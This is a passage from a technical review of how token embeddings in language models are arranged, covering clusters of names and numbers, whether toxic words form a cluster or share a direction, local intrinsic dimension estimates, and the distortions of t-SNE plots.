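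The way Khatir and colleagues selected the communities inflates the scores for names. In ALBERT, they counted a community as first names only if at least 70% of its tokens were among the 1,000 most popular names of some country, so precision could hardly fall below 0.7. They also assigned each community to whichever country fit best. The scores for places were more mixed, with 0.80 for the United States, 0.74 for Japan and 0.41 for both Germany and France. Some errors came from the database, which lists "Carolina" as a city in Brazil. In Llama 3, precision for the larger name communities ranged from 0.50 to 0.81.

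In one ALBERT community of 946 tokens, 85% are male names, which a random division of the vocabulary would be unlikely to produce. Capital letters can't explain the grouping either, because ALBERT converts all text to lower case. However, the 85% is a measure of precision, which doesn't count the names outside such communities, so we can't conclude from it whether names as a whole form a cluster.

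T5's vocabulary has 4,328 words in more than one capitalisation, for a total of 8,887 tokens. Khatir and colleagues found that 80% of these tokens were in the same community as their variants with six neighbours, and 85% with 25 neighbours. RoBERTa's k-means groups, by contrast, often separated capitalised from lower-case words. The models and methods differ, and so do the sizes of the groups, since T5's communities averaged only about seven tokens with 25 neighbours. " Chocolate" and " chocolate" could be close neighbours in RoBERTa and still be on opposite sides of a k-means boundary, like 25 and 26 in the example.

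One large community in ALBERT has 903 tokens to do with religion, the military, politics and similar topics. Khatir and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to name the theme of each subgroup, and then had GPT-4 and a human annotator sort the words under those names. Precision was between 0.64 and 0.84, but these scores are partly circular because the names came from the subgroups they were used to test.

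Agreement between models is stronger evidence because it needs no labels. Khatir and colleagues compared each shared token's five nearest neighbours in pairs of models. ALBERT's largest version and a 3-billion-parameter T5 had 61% of these neighbours in common, and the same T5 had 62% in common with a Llama 3 model of similar size. The overlap between random embeddings would be close to zero. Some of the shared neighbours are probably spelling variants, though ALBERT has no capitalised ones. Khatir and colleagues also edited some of the name communities to see whether a model's bias changed.

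### Numbers next to their successors

In ALBERT, numbers and symbols separated clearly from other tokens and then split into years, whole numbers, prices, percentages, fractions, and ratios or times such as "3:30". The whole numbers split further by hundreds.

Khatir and colleagues also tested whether the numbers were in order. A number x passes if it is among the k nearest neighbours of both x − 1 and x + 1. The table gives the share of numbers that passed.

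| Group | Tokens | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–100 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 100–262 | 115 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 263–300 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 300–400 | 82 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Above 400 | 110 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Years 1816–2021 | 203 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The strict scores, for k = 1, can't be right as defined. If 1950 is the nearest neighbour of both 1949 and 1951, then 1952 can't also be the nearest neighbour of 1951, so 1952 fails. At most about half of a run of consecutive numbers can pass, but the scores are 0.86 for years and 0.68 for 0–100. The program may have counted one more neighbour than labelled.

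The scores for k = 3 are possible, and they are very high. If each year's neighbours were random members of the group of years, a year would pass with a probability of about (3/202)², or 1 in 4,500, but 96% passed. The test only checks each number's nearest neighbours, so the years could lie along a curve of any shape.

Other models show similar order. Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer BERT on Wikipedia for *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, and the two tokens most similar to "15th" in that model are "14th" and "16th". *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that number embeddings are highly consistent across models and follow wave-like patterns. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J, which resembles ALBERT's division by hundreds, but it measured the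 output of the first layer rather than the token embeddings themselves.

Frequency might explain part of the order, since neighbouring years occur about equally often in text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a related pattern that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. How often each number occurs in text also varies with these periods. To isolate the effect of frequency, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on text after replacing every number with a random one, drawn according to the original frequencies.

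The repeating pattern remained, so frequency alone can produce it. But a linear classifier could no longer identify a number's last digit from its embedding. Its score fell from 85 with the original text to about 0 with the random numbers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Moving whole sequences of numbers from one text to another, which kept the numbers' relations to each other but not to the surrounding words, gave a score of 29. Linear separability therefore depends heavily on the contexts in which numbers appear. Running Khatir and colleagues' order test on the same models would show whether numerical order depends on them as much.

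### The trend from east to west

Khatir and colleagues also plotted ALBERT's name and place communities with UMAP. Japanese names and places were on the left and European and American ones on the right, and the plot generally ran from east at the bottom left to west at the top right. The researchers suggest that the input embeddings may capture geographical relationships.

This claim is much weaker than the results for numbers because it depends on the two-dimensional layout, which they avoided when looking for communities. UMAP doesn't place distant groups reliably, and they noticed the diagonal only after making the plot.

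The trend could still be real. Names from neighbouring countries often appear in the same texts, which would bring their embeddings closer together. One could test this by comparing the distances between the centres of the communities in the full space with distances on a map.

### Tokens that join no larger group

Tzach and colleagues looked for groups among the roughly 30,000 token embeddings of their six-layer BERT. They linked two tokens only if each was among the few tokens with the highest cosine similarity to the other, and counted all tokens connected by a chain of links as one group.

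| Links allowed per token | Tokens on their own | Tokens in pairs | Largest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13,397 | 6,254 | 44 |
| 3 | 11,601 | 4,520 | 164 |
| 4 | Not given | Not given | 695 |

With two or three links, more than half of the tokens were alone or in a pair. The paper also gives a higher count of 20,460 single tokens, but that count is based on which words the whole model confused with one another when filling in blanks, not on its embeddings.

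The larger groups were often poor. With three links per token, one group connected "feelings", "topographic" and "financing" through a chain of intermediate words, while the twelve months were split among several groups. With four, "attack", "unable" and "similar" were in the same group. This is partly due to the method, since allowing only two or three links per token makes small groups and thin chains likely.

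Using the same number of neighbours for every token also ignores differences in how close those neighbours are. The nearest neighbours of "15th" have cosines of about 0.9 with it. Those of "diego" are "francisco" at 0.65, "bernardino" at 0.63 and the padding token, which fills up short inputs, at 0.59. The average cosine between two tokens is about 0.45, so the padding token is only slightly closer to "diego" than a random token is.

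## Whether toxic words form a cluster

Dey and colleagues saw no group of toxic tokens in their plot of Mistral 7B, but Grindrod and Grindrod found six k-means groups in RoBERTa that were sensitive to ratings of how taboo a word is. Miyashita reports objectionable words along some singular directions of Qwen2.5-1.5B's output matrix. Several papers since 2021 also describe a "toxic subspace" inside language models. These findings are compatible, because tokens can share a direction and still be scattered among other tokens.

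### A shared direction without a cluster

Suppose a made-up vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each embedded in 1,000 dimensions. Every coordinate is an independent random number with a variance of 1, and the 500 toxic tokens have 4 added to their first coordinate.

The squared distance between two toxic tokens averages 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. Between a toxic token and a non-toxic token, it averages 2,000 + 4² = 2,016. The distances are therefore about 44.7 and 44.9. They differ by about 0.2, or 0.4%, while the distances between random pairs have a standard deviation of about 1. On average, a toxic token would have roughly 0.6 other toxic tokens among its 30 nearest neighbours, compared with 0.3 by chance. t-SNE uses these neighbours to position the tokens, so its plot would show the toxic tokens scattered.

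Along the first coordinate, however, toxic tokens average 4 and the others average 0. A threshold at 2 misplaces only about 2.3% of each class, which leaves 489 toxic tokens and about 1,130 harmless ones above it. Because the toxic class is so small, most of the tokens above the threshold are harmless, even though the direction separates the two classes well.

PCA could miss this direction too. The shift adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 4² = 0.16 to the variance along the first coordinate, raising it from 1 to about 1.16. That is less than the variance of about 1.30 that the first principal component would have by chance in 50,000 tokens with no structure.

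Someone who doesn't know the direction in advance has to estimate it from examples. An estimate made by subtracting the average of the other tokens from the average of 100 toxic tokens would be about 38 degrees off, and the error on new tokens would rise from 2.3% to about 6%. The variance in real embeddings is less even than in this example, so the figures would differ.

### Taboo words in RoBERTa and Qwen

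Grindrod and Grindrod have taboo ratings for 1,085 tokens, about five per group. They discount two of the six sensitive groups because each contained only one rated token. They identify these two as groups 82 and 168 in one passage but as 68 and 82 in another. They had already labelled three of the other four groups "medical terms", "sex, gender, and sexual terms" and "negative events". They say the medical group counts as sensitive because it includes words such as "cancer" and "tumour", which people may avoid saying but which aren't toxic.

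None of the 67 labelled groups consists of swear words. The taboo words that stand out in RoBERTa seem to lie with other words on the same topic, which is compatible with toxic tokens being scattered in Mistral. But the groups average about 250 tokens, so a tight cluster of a few dozen swear words could go unnoticed inside a larger group.

Miyashita's result looks more like a shared direction than a cluster. The average cosine similarity between the top 20 tokens on the directions in question is below 0.20, so a typical pair is at least 78 degrees apart, and the words come from unrelated domains. They appear both before and after instruction tuning, with similar scores. But Miyashita withholds the words, so readers can't check from the paper whether they are slurs, sexual terms or something else, or how many of the 20 are objectionable. Miyashita also acknowledges that cultures may disagree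 about which words are harmful.

The same analysis of GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-2-2B found no such words. This is only weak evidence that toxic tokens share no direction in those models, because Miyashita examined only the first 30 directions, out of 2,880 in GPT-OSS-120B and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, and the direction of a small class could easily rank lower.

### The toxic subspace

In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) worked with BERT's vectors for whole sentences, not its token embeddings. They used a classifier to blank out words in each toxic sentence, one at a time, until the estimated probability of toxicity fell below 0.25. In "You're a complete idiot", for example, they blanked out "idiot". They subtracted BERT's vector for each blanked sentence from its vector for the original, ran PCA on the differences, and kept seven directions.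 Finally, they removed these directions from the sentence vectors and counted how many of 1,000 toxic sentences a second classifier still flagged.

| Source of the sentences | Flagged before removal | Flagged after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments | 834 | 0 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 867 | 14 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | 890 | 98 |

Directions found in one dataset also worked on the other two, where at most 170 of 1,000 toxic sentences were still flagged. This suggests that the directions are not specific to one dataset.

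The drop towards zero in the table doesn't show that the seven directions contain all the information about toxicity. The second classifier had learned from unaltered vectors, and removing any direction can push vectors across its fixed boundary. When Wang and colleagues removed only the fifth direction of the original PCA, the classifier labelled 1,978 of 2,000 sentences toxic, although only 1,000 were. The removal can't have made harmless sentences toxic, so the drop in the table may also be partly a shift across the boundary. Retraining the classifier on the altered vectors would show how much information was left, and removing seven random directions would be a useful control.

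Most later work also concerns vectors inside the model. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) finds that pushing the output of a model's feed-forward layers towards a toxic direction keeps its text toxic, while pushing it the other way lowers the toxicity score towards zero. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) concludes that one direction isn't enough for the whole network and fits a separate one at each chosen layer. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) failed to find any valid direction using a set of 274,000 statements about minority groups. Removing one candidate made the model's output unintelligible. Removing another stopped outright refusals, but the model still didn't write toxic text. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) grouped the contextual vectors of tokens in toxic comments. Most of the largest groups contained function words and other frequent words, but profanity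 and slurs grouped together in some smaller ones.

*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) takes a toxic direction from each of several layers of GPT-2 and lists the tokens that score highest along it. For one middle layer, they are all swear words. For the first layer they include "Painter" and "favour", and for the last they include "and", "the" and "a". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so at least some swear words share a direction in its token embeddings. The lists contain only the highest-scoring tokens, so they don't show where other toxic tokens fall.

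In OLMo-1B the match is much looser. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) lists the 50 tokens closest to a toxicity direction. A few are slurs and insults, but the list also includes words like "lava" and "rapper" and many fragments. A real direction could still produce such a mixture, as the made-up example shows, because harmless tokens vastly outnumber toxic ones. But so could a poor estimate, and we can't tell which it is from the list alone.

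The method in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) is closer to the output matrix. It starts from the gradient of a toxic token's log-probability with respect to the model's last internal vector h. If h goes straight into the output matrix, this gradient is

∇ₕ log P(y) = o_y − Σᵥ P(v) oᵥ,

where o_y is the output row of the toxic token y and the sum is the average of all rows, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. A singular value decomposition of many such gradients then gives the "toxicity subspace", which is therefore built largely from the toxic tokens' own rows. But this decomposition would return leading directions for any set of tokens, including fruits or prepositions. To show that the directions are specific to toxicity, one would have to compare how toxic and other tokens score along them.

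### Profane words in older word vectors

The best evidence on single words comes from an older kind of embedding. In *Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces*, Hahn, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) used 300-dimensional vectors for German words, trained on 50 million tweets. They paired up to 100 insults for people with neutral nouns such as "Mann" (man) and "Frau" (woman), then used PCA to find a profane subspace of 15 to 111 dimensions. They fitted a linear classifier in this subspace and tested it on unseen words, with 25 profane and 25 neutral words of each kind.

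| Test words | Best F1 score (100 is perfect) |
| --- | --- |
| Nouns for people | 96.0 |
| Other nouns | 89.9 |
| Verbs and adjectives | 100 |

The classifier was trained only on nouns for people, so its success with verbs and adjectives suggests that profane words of different kinds have something in common. Part of what they share could be frequency, because "Mann" and "Frau" are much more common than most insults. Hahn and colleagues do not report controlling for frequency.

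In the same study, the nearest neighbours of "Scheisse" (shit) were misspellings and variants such as "Scheiße", and those of "Spast" (dumbass) included "Vollspast" (complete dumbass). Profane words could therefore be linearly separable even though the neighbours of each were mainly variants of itself. A naive count of profane neighbours would include these variants and make it look as if there were a profane cluster.

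Whether slurs cluster can depend on the training text. *4chan & 8chan embeddings* (2020) describes word vectors trained on posts from two forums known for abusive language. In these vectors, the nearest neighbours of slurs include many different slurs. People on the forums often use one slur where another would fit, so training on word prediction would bring the slurs' vectors together. Broad web text also contains these words in news reports, quotations, song lyrics and discussions of language, so training on it could move their vectors apart.

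Deliberate training can also create a toxic cluster. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding layer to move similar words closer together and keep dissimilar ones at least a fixed distance apart. One version used a list of bad words so that a toxicity detector would treat them alike. The researchers argue that this extra step is needed because ordinary training often fails to capture such relationships, but they don't measure how the same words are arranged in a large language model's embeddings.

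### Which tokens count as toxic

These studies look for different sets of words. Grindrod and Grindrod point out that some taboo words, such as "goddam", are not slurs. Hahn and colleagues distinguish profanity from hate speech because either can occur without the other. Wang and colleagues' classifier blanked out words including "liar" and "hateful", which few lists of offensive words would contain.

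Slurs, expletives, sexual terms and medical terms differ in grammar and topic, so one would expect several groups even if each kind of word were tightly clustered. "Bitch", like "bank", has a single embedding for all its senses, so a model uses the same embedding for the insult and for the word in text about dog breeding.

Many offensive words have no embedding of their own. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, compared a list of 965 "bad words" with GPT-4o's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and found 126 of them, or 13%. Mistral's vocabulary is less than a sixth as large, so it probably contains fewer. Dey and colleagues could therefore have coloured only a small, unrepresentative part of toxic English.

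The rest of the offensive words are split into fragments. GPT-4o has tokens for the last five letters of a racial slur in lower case, in capitals and with an added "s". Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that these fragments carry some of the slur's meaning. But some harmless words end in the same letters. In GPT-4's vocabulary, "bigger" has its own token but "digger" doesn't, so the fragment may also help to spell "digger". Such fragments have mixed uses, but leaving them out of the set of toxic tokens would exclude some of the worst words.

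### A test for one model

To settle the question for Mistral 7B, someone would first have to choose a list of toxic tokens before looking at any plot, and publish it. The list should mark slurs, expletives, sexual terms and fragments separately, so that others can repeat the test with a narrower definition of toxicity. Capitalised, spaced and misspelled versions of a word should count as one word.

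The next step is to count neighbours in all 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the list has 100 words, each represented by one token, in a vocabulary of 32,000. By chance, each would have about 0.09 other toxic tokens among its 30 nearest neighbours, or about 9 across the list, out of a possible 3,000. A total of 20 or 30 would suggest some order but no cluster, as in the made-up example, while a total in the thousands would mean that the words cluster. Repeating the count for each category would show whether slurs cluster even if toxic words as a whole don't.

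These totals should be compared with totals for control words that have the same frequency in the training text, the same part of speech, and similar spacing and capitalization. Frequency is especially important because some offensive tokens are poorly trained. The Chinese part of GPT-4o's vocabulary includes long strings from pornographic and gambling websites. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) attributes such entries to differences between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found undertrained tokens that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

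Similar gambling strings in GPT-OSS-120B would look like a cluster whatever they mean, because their output rows are close to the origin. Miyashita added up the absolute sizes of each row's coordinates along all singular directions. The total averaged 9.95 across tokens but was about 0.87 for a dense group of these strings. Rows that close to the origin must also be close to one another. Frequency-matched controls would reveal this effect, but they require the training text or a good substitute. A model with public training text, such as OLMo, would therefore be easier to test than Mistral.

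A separate test could fit a shared direction on half of the toxic words and their controls, keeping all variants of a word in the same half, then measure how well that direction separates toxic words from controls in the other half. Repeating this with random sets of equally common words in place of the toxic words would show how much of the score comes from chance.

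## Measurements of dimension around each token

Counting a token's neighbours can also show the local dimension, which is the number of independent directions the nearby tokens spread into. The more steeply the count climbs as the radius grows, the higher the local dimension. This matters for plots because a page has only two dimensions. Estimates of local dimension can vary widely with the radius used. One paper reports a median of 389 for GPT-2 at small radii and 14 at large ones.

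### Dimension as a slope

Suppose points lie one unit apart along a straight line. A point in the middle has 20 others within a distance of 10 and 40 within 20, so doubling the radius doubles the count. On a large flat disc with one point per unit of area, a point near the centre has about 314 others within 10 and 1,257 within 20, so doubling the radius quadruples the count. In d dimensions the count N grows with the radius r as

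N(r) ≈ C·rᵈ, or log N(r) ≈ log C + d·log r.

A graph of log N against log r is therefore a straight line with slope d. The slope is log(40/20)/log(20/10) = 1 for the line and log(1,257/314)/log(20/10) = 2 for the disc.

The slope can change with the radius. A long strip 10 units wide looks like a disc at a radius of 3 and like a line at a radius of 100, so its local dimension is 2 at the first radius and 1 at the second.

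The slope also fixes how much farther away the 1,000th neighbour is than the 10th. The ratio is 100 to the power 1/d.

| Local dimension | Distance to 1,000th neighbour ÷ distance to 10th |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 1.10 |
| 500 | 1.01 |

A local dimension of 500 around a token means that its 10th and 1,000th nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it. Estimates that high depend on tiny differences in distance.

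### Numerals and other tokens in three models

In 2024, Robinson and colleagues fitted a slope around every token in GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral. They first tried the method on shapes of known dimension and got median estimates of 0.98 for a circle, 1.97 for the surface of a sphere and 1.91 for a disc. None of their test shapes had more than three dimensions, so these checks don't show how accurate the method is when the dimension is in the hundreds.

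| Model | Dimensions of the full space | Median for non-numeric tokens | Median for numeric tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 498 | 15.8 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 10.5 | 6.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 5.64 | 2.83 |

On a poster for their 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues divide the dimension estimates for GPT-2's tokens into three groups. Numerals, months, days of the week and compass directions have the lowest values, single English words come next, and word fragments mostly have the highest. This order makes sense if a token with close relatives has some neighbours much nearer than others, which flattens the slope.

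The comparison between models is less reliable because the fits started at different points. The fit started at the 10th nearest token for GPT-2, but at about the 100th for Llemma and the 150th for Mistral. In those two models, all the nearer tokens were equally far away, so including them would have made the slope almost vertical.

Robinson and colleagues warn that Llemma and Mistral have too few numerals for reliable statistics, but they still write that nearly half of these numerals are isolated, with a local dimension of zero. By their own quartiles, however, only a quarter of Llemma's numerals have values below 4.92, so no more than about a quarter can be at zero. Because the fit starts late, it would also leave out all 44 of Llemma's numerals if they formed a tight cluster. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that Llemma's numerals are far from one another.

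### Does a tight group of numerals explain weak arithmetic?

Robinson and colleagues infer from these measurements that GPT-2 must be poor at mathematics. All three models are transformers, which compute continuous functions, so a model should map neighbouring numerals to neighbouring outputs, making those numerals nearly interchangeable. The researchers argue that the numerals lie farther apart in Llemma and Mistral, so these models can distinguish them better.

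A network can be continuous and still move any two distinct embeddings as far apart as training requires. Multiplying by 100, for example, is a continuous operation that turns a gap of 0.01 into a gap of 1.

The numerals' positions also carry information about their values, so tokens can lie close together and still be arranged in a way that is useful for arithmetic. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that the nearest neighbours of "56" in a larger version of GPT-2 include "57", "58", "54" and "55". Khatir and colleagues found similar order in ALBERT, and in Fu and colleagues' model a linear classifier could usually recover a number's last digit.

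Comparing the models doesn't support the argument either, because the models differ in too many other ways. Llemma and Mistral have more than 50 times as many parameters as this GPT-2, their tokenizers split most numbers into single digits, and Llemma's developers trained it for mathematics. Any of these differences could explain better arithmetic.

### Testing for a smooth surface

Many methods assume that data lie near a manifold, a shape that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension up close. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, but a disc with a piece of string attached isn't a manifold, because the dimension changes where the string meets the disc. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues based a statistical test of this assumption on the counting curve.

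If a token lies on a manifold that doesn't bend too sharply, the token's curve should keep the same slope at small radii. Robinson and colleagues reject this hypothesis when the slope changes with a p-value below 0.001. They also test a looser hypothesis, the fiber bundle, which allows a surface with some thickness, such as the strip. There the slope may fall as the radius grows, as it does from 2 to 1 for the strip, but may not rise. The following table lists the rejections they report, and its last column shows how many an exact test would give by chance at this threshold if every neighbourhood were smooth.

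| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

Most of the manifold rejections could be due to chance, unless the published p-values already correct for the number of tokens. Seven rejections remain significant under a strict correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tokens. They are for " Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, " CV" in Mistral, and " psychotic" in Pythia. The test therefore seems to detect some real irregularities, but far fewer than a reader would infer from the table.

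Robinson and colleagues propose that irregular tokens have several meanings. For example, "Monitor" can be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. But many English words have several meanings, and the researchers don't check whether irregular tokens have more than others do. GPT-2's list also includes " playground", " youngster" and " Disney", which are less obviously ambiguous. The researchers attribute the differences between Llemma's and Mistral's lists to how each model was trained, but the lists would also differ if they were made up largely of chance results.

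Even a genuine rejection doesn't establish that the token belongs to a cluster. A tight group with a gap around it can cause a rejection, because the curve goes flat and then rises steeply, but so can a change in dimension near the token or a sharp bend in the surface. A token that passes the test may still have an irregular neighbourhood, since the test can't confirm smoothness, only reject it.

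A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if its bends can be arbitrarily sharp, so the results can only rule out surfaces with limited curvature. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) drops the assumption that the whole vocabulary lies on a single smooth surface, but still assumes that tokens in a small enough neighbourhood lie near one.

Robinson and colleagues also expect prompts with irregular tokens to get less stable responses. Their theorem gives conditions under which irregularities persist in the output of a "generic" transformer. It requires collecting more than 2wd/ℓ output tokens but no more than w, where w is the number of tokens in the prompt window, d is the dimension of a manifold containing the tokens, and ℓ is the number of coordinates in the embeddings. For Mistral, with a small-radius median of 48 and a window of 1,000 tokens, 24 output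 tokens are enough. For GPT-2 with the same window, the small-radius median of 389 would require 1,014 output tokens, which exceeds the window, while the large-radius median of 14 would require only 37. Whether the theorem applies to GPT-2 therefore depends on the radius. Even where it applies, it doesn't predict how much a response would change.

### A few short embeddings can inflate the estimate

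GPT-2's small-radius median of 389, in a space of 768 dimensions, is suspiciously high, because such methods tend to underestimate high dimensions. Using a related method, *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) reports an estimate of only 130 for random points that fill 300 dimensions. The GPT-2 median therefore probably has some cause other than the true dimension around each token.

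Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces the inflated estimates to a hub, Quemy's term for a group of embeddings that are shorter than the rest. Two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart if both have length 1. If one has length 0.1 instead, they are 1.005 apart, and if it has length 0.2, they are 1.02 apart. A token's nearest neighbours are therefore mostly short embeddings, regardless of meaning, and all are nearly the same distance away. If the 10th neighbour is at 1.005 and the 100th at 1.02, the slope is 155.

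In GPT-2 the differences in length are smaller, but they still matter. Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 of the tokens before and after removing the shortest tenth of the model's embeddings. He also tried a standard estimator of dimension that uses each token's 20 nearest neighbours. It divides the distance to the 20th neighbour by the distance to each nearer one, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average.

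| GPT-2 median | All tokens | Without the shortest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope at small radii | 507 | 41 |
| Slope at large radii | 46 | 57 |
| 20 nearest neighbours | 52 | 24 |

Before the removal, 82% of the tokens had a small-radius estimate above 300, and afterwards none did. This is because estimates fell for the tokens that stayed in, not because the removal took out tokens with high values. In the 20-neighbour version, 93.5% of the remaining tokens got a lower estimate, and the removed tokens had a median of only 14. Scaling all embeddings to the same length, without removing any, also gave a median of 24.

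Quemy's medians for the full table differ from the published 389 and 14 because he used another sample and the default radii in the released code. Two reasonable choices give medians of 14 and 46 at "large" radii, which is another reason not to quote a single number as GPT-2's dimension. The number of tokens with rejections hardly changed, falling from three to two, and chance would give about four.

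Short embeddings also distort estimates for whole vocabularies. Kataiwa and colleagues found that the dimension of Pythia's embedding matrix rises from 27 in the 160-million-parameter model to 122 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Quemy reproduced these figures with the same method, which uses five neighbours per token, but the rise almost disappeared when he removed the shortest tenth of the embeddings.

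| Model | All tokens | Without the shortest tenth | All scaled to equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia 160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia 12B | 122 | 17 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |

Removing a random tenth instead left the estimates about the same or raised them slightly. In Pythia 160M, 27 padding rows, which don't stand for any token, are enough to raise the estimate from 10 back to 26.

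A hub might also explain why the nearest 100 or so tokens in Llemma, and 150 in Mistral, are all equally far away. Robinson and colleagues suspect rounding, but a tightly packed group of rarely trained tokens would have the same effect. The non-printing characters that form a tiny cluster in both models' plots are obvious candidates, though Quemy didn't test these two models. In an early version of the 2025 paper, Llemma's small-radius median was more than a million, even though the space has only 4,096 dimensions. At large radii the medians are 14 for GPT-2, 11 for Llemma and 6 for Mistral, so most of the contrast between GPT-2 and the other two in the 2024 table disappears.

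Low dimension can still be a real property of embeddings. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) scaled older word vectors to equal length, which removes the effect of short rows, and compared them with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. The estimated dimension was 26 to 27 for the real vectors and 61 to 71 for the random ones. After retraining on text with shuffled word order, at most 13% of this gap remained, so the gap comes mostly from the contexts in which words appear. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on the token embeddings of a large language model.

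### Low dimension and coherent neighbours

Lee and colleagues measured dimension by running PCA on a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counting the components needed to explain 95% of the variance, rather than by using a slope. These examples come from GPT-2 medium, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions.

| Token | Components | Some of its nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
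| police | 577 | cops, Officers, RCMP, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| Random vector | 605 | ranch, aval, neighb |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zipper |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip |

Tokens with low values tend to have neighbours that belong together, while those with high values mostly don't. Lee and colleagues judged this by reading the neighbour lists for about a dozen tokens, so the pattern is tentative and worth testing. They also describe the dimensions as low, but the baseline doesn't really support this, since the examples range from 16% below the value for a random vector to 5% above it. They note that the absolute values depend on the settings, but that the ordering persisted when they varied the number of neighbours and the share of variance.

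The size of a class affects this measure. GPT-2 has enough numerals to supply nearly all of the 1,200 neighbours of "56". There are far fewer than 1,200 car makers, so the figure for "Nissan" mostly describes tokens unrelated to cars. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, ran into a similar problem with contextual embeddings. Nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, the order reversed.

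Lee and colleagues compared models more systematically. They wrote each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models of the same family. For most tokens the weights were very similar, even though the models have different numbers of dimensions. Dimension estimates for 500 tokens also correlated strongly within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but not within Gemma 2. The similarities make it unlikely that the neighbourhoods are accidents of a single training run, but they may not extend across families, because models in a family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training text.

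### What a flat plot loses

The lowest median dimension measured for GPT-2 is 14. At that dimension, a token's 1,000th neighbour is only 1.39 times as far away as its 10th. In a two-dimensional plot with evenly spaced dots, it would be 10 times as far away.

A plot could keep these distances correct for one token by placing the 990 intermediate tokens in a ring around it, with an inner radius of 1 and an outer radius of 1.39. The ring's area is about 2.9, so the dots would be about 0.05 apart. In the full space, two of these tokens in unrelated directions from the central one are at least 1.4 apart. The plot would therefore create hundreds of false neighbours among the tokens in the ring. With a local dimension of 41, the ring would be even thinner.

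Plots probably lose more information for some tokens than for others. GPT-2's numerals have a lower local dimension than its word fragments, so a plot can show the distances between numerals somewhat more faithfully. The estimates are 15.8 and 498, but the true difference is likely to be much smaller because short embeddings inflate the higher figure. When Quemy removed short embeddings and split each vocabulary into regions of up to 800 tokens, the estimate for a typical region was within about 10% of the estimate for the whole vocabulary. Averages over hundreds of tokens could still hide a small class with a low dimension.

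Short embeddings can also distort t-SNE plots directly, since t-SNE normally picks neighbours by Euclidean distance. In Qwen 3.8-27B, 99.7% of tokens outside the shortest tenth have their nearest neighbour within that tenth. A t-SNE plot of the model's raw embeddings would therefore draw nearly every token towards the same few thousand embeddings, regardless of meaning. A second plot with all embeddings scaled to equal length would show which groups depend on differences in length.

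## What has been proved about t-SNE's distortions

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are round, large and far apart. They have also proved that it can draw sharply separated groups from data in which the clusters barely exist. Token embeddings don't meet the conditions for the first result, and several of their features make distortions like the second likely.

### When t-SNE must separate clusters

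The earliest guarantee covers SNE, t-SNE's predecessor, and a variant of t-SNE, but not t-SNE. In *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters*, Shaham and Steinerberger (2017) assume clusters of equal size, each at most 1 unit across, with gaps of at least √(5 ln N) between them, where N is the number of clusters. For 100 clusters, the minimum gap is 4.8 units.

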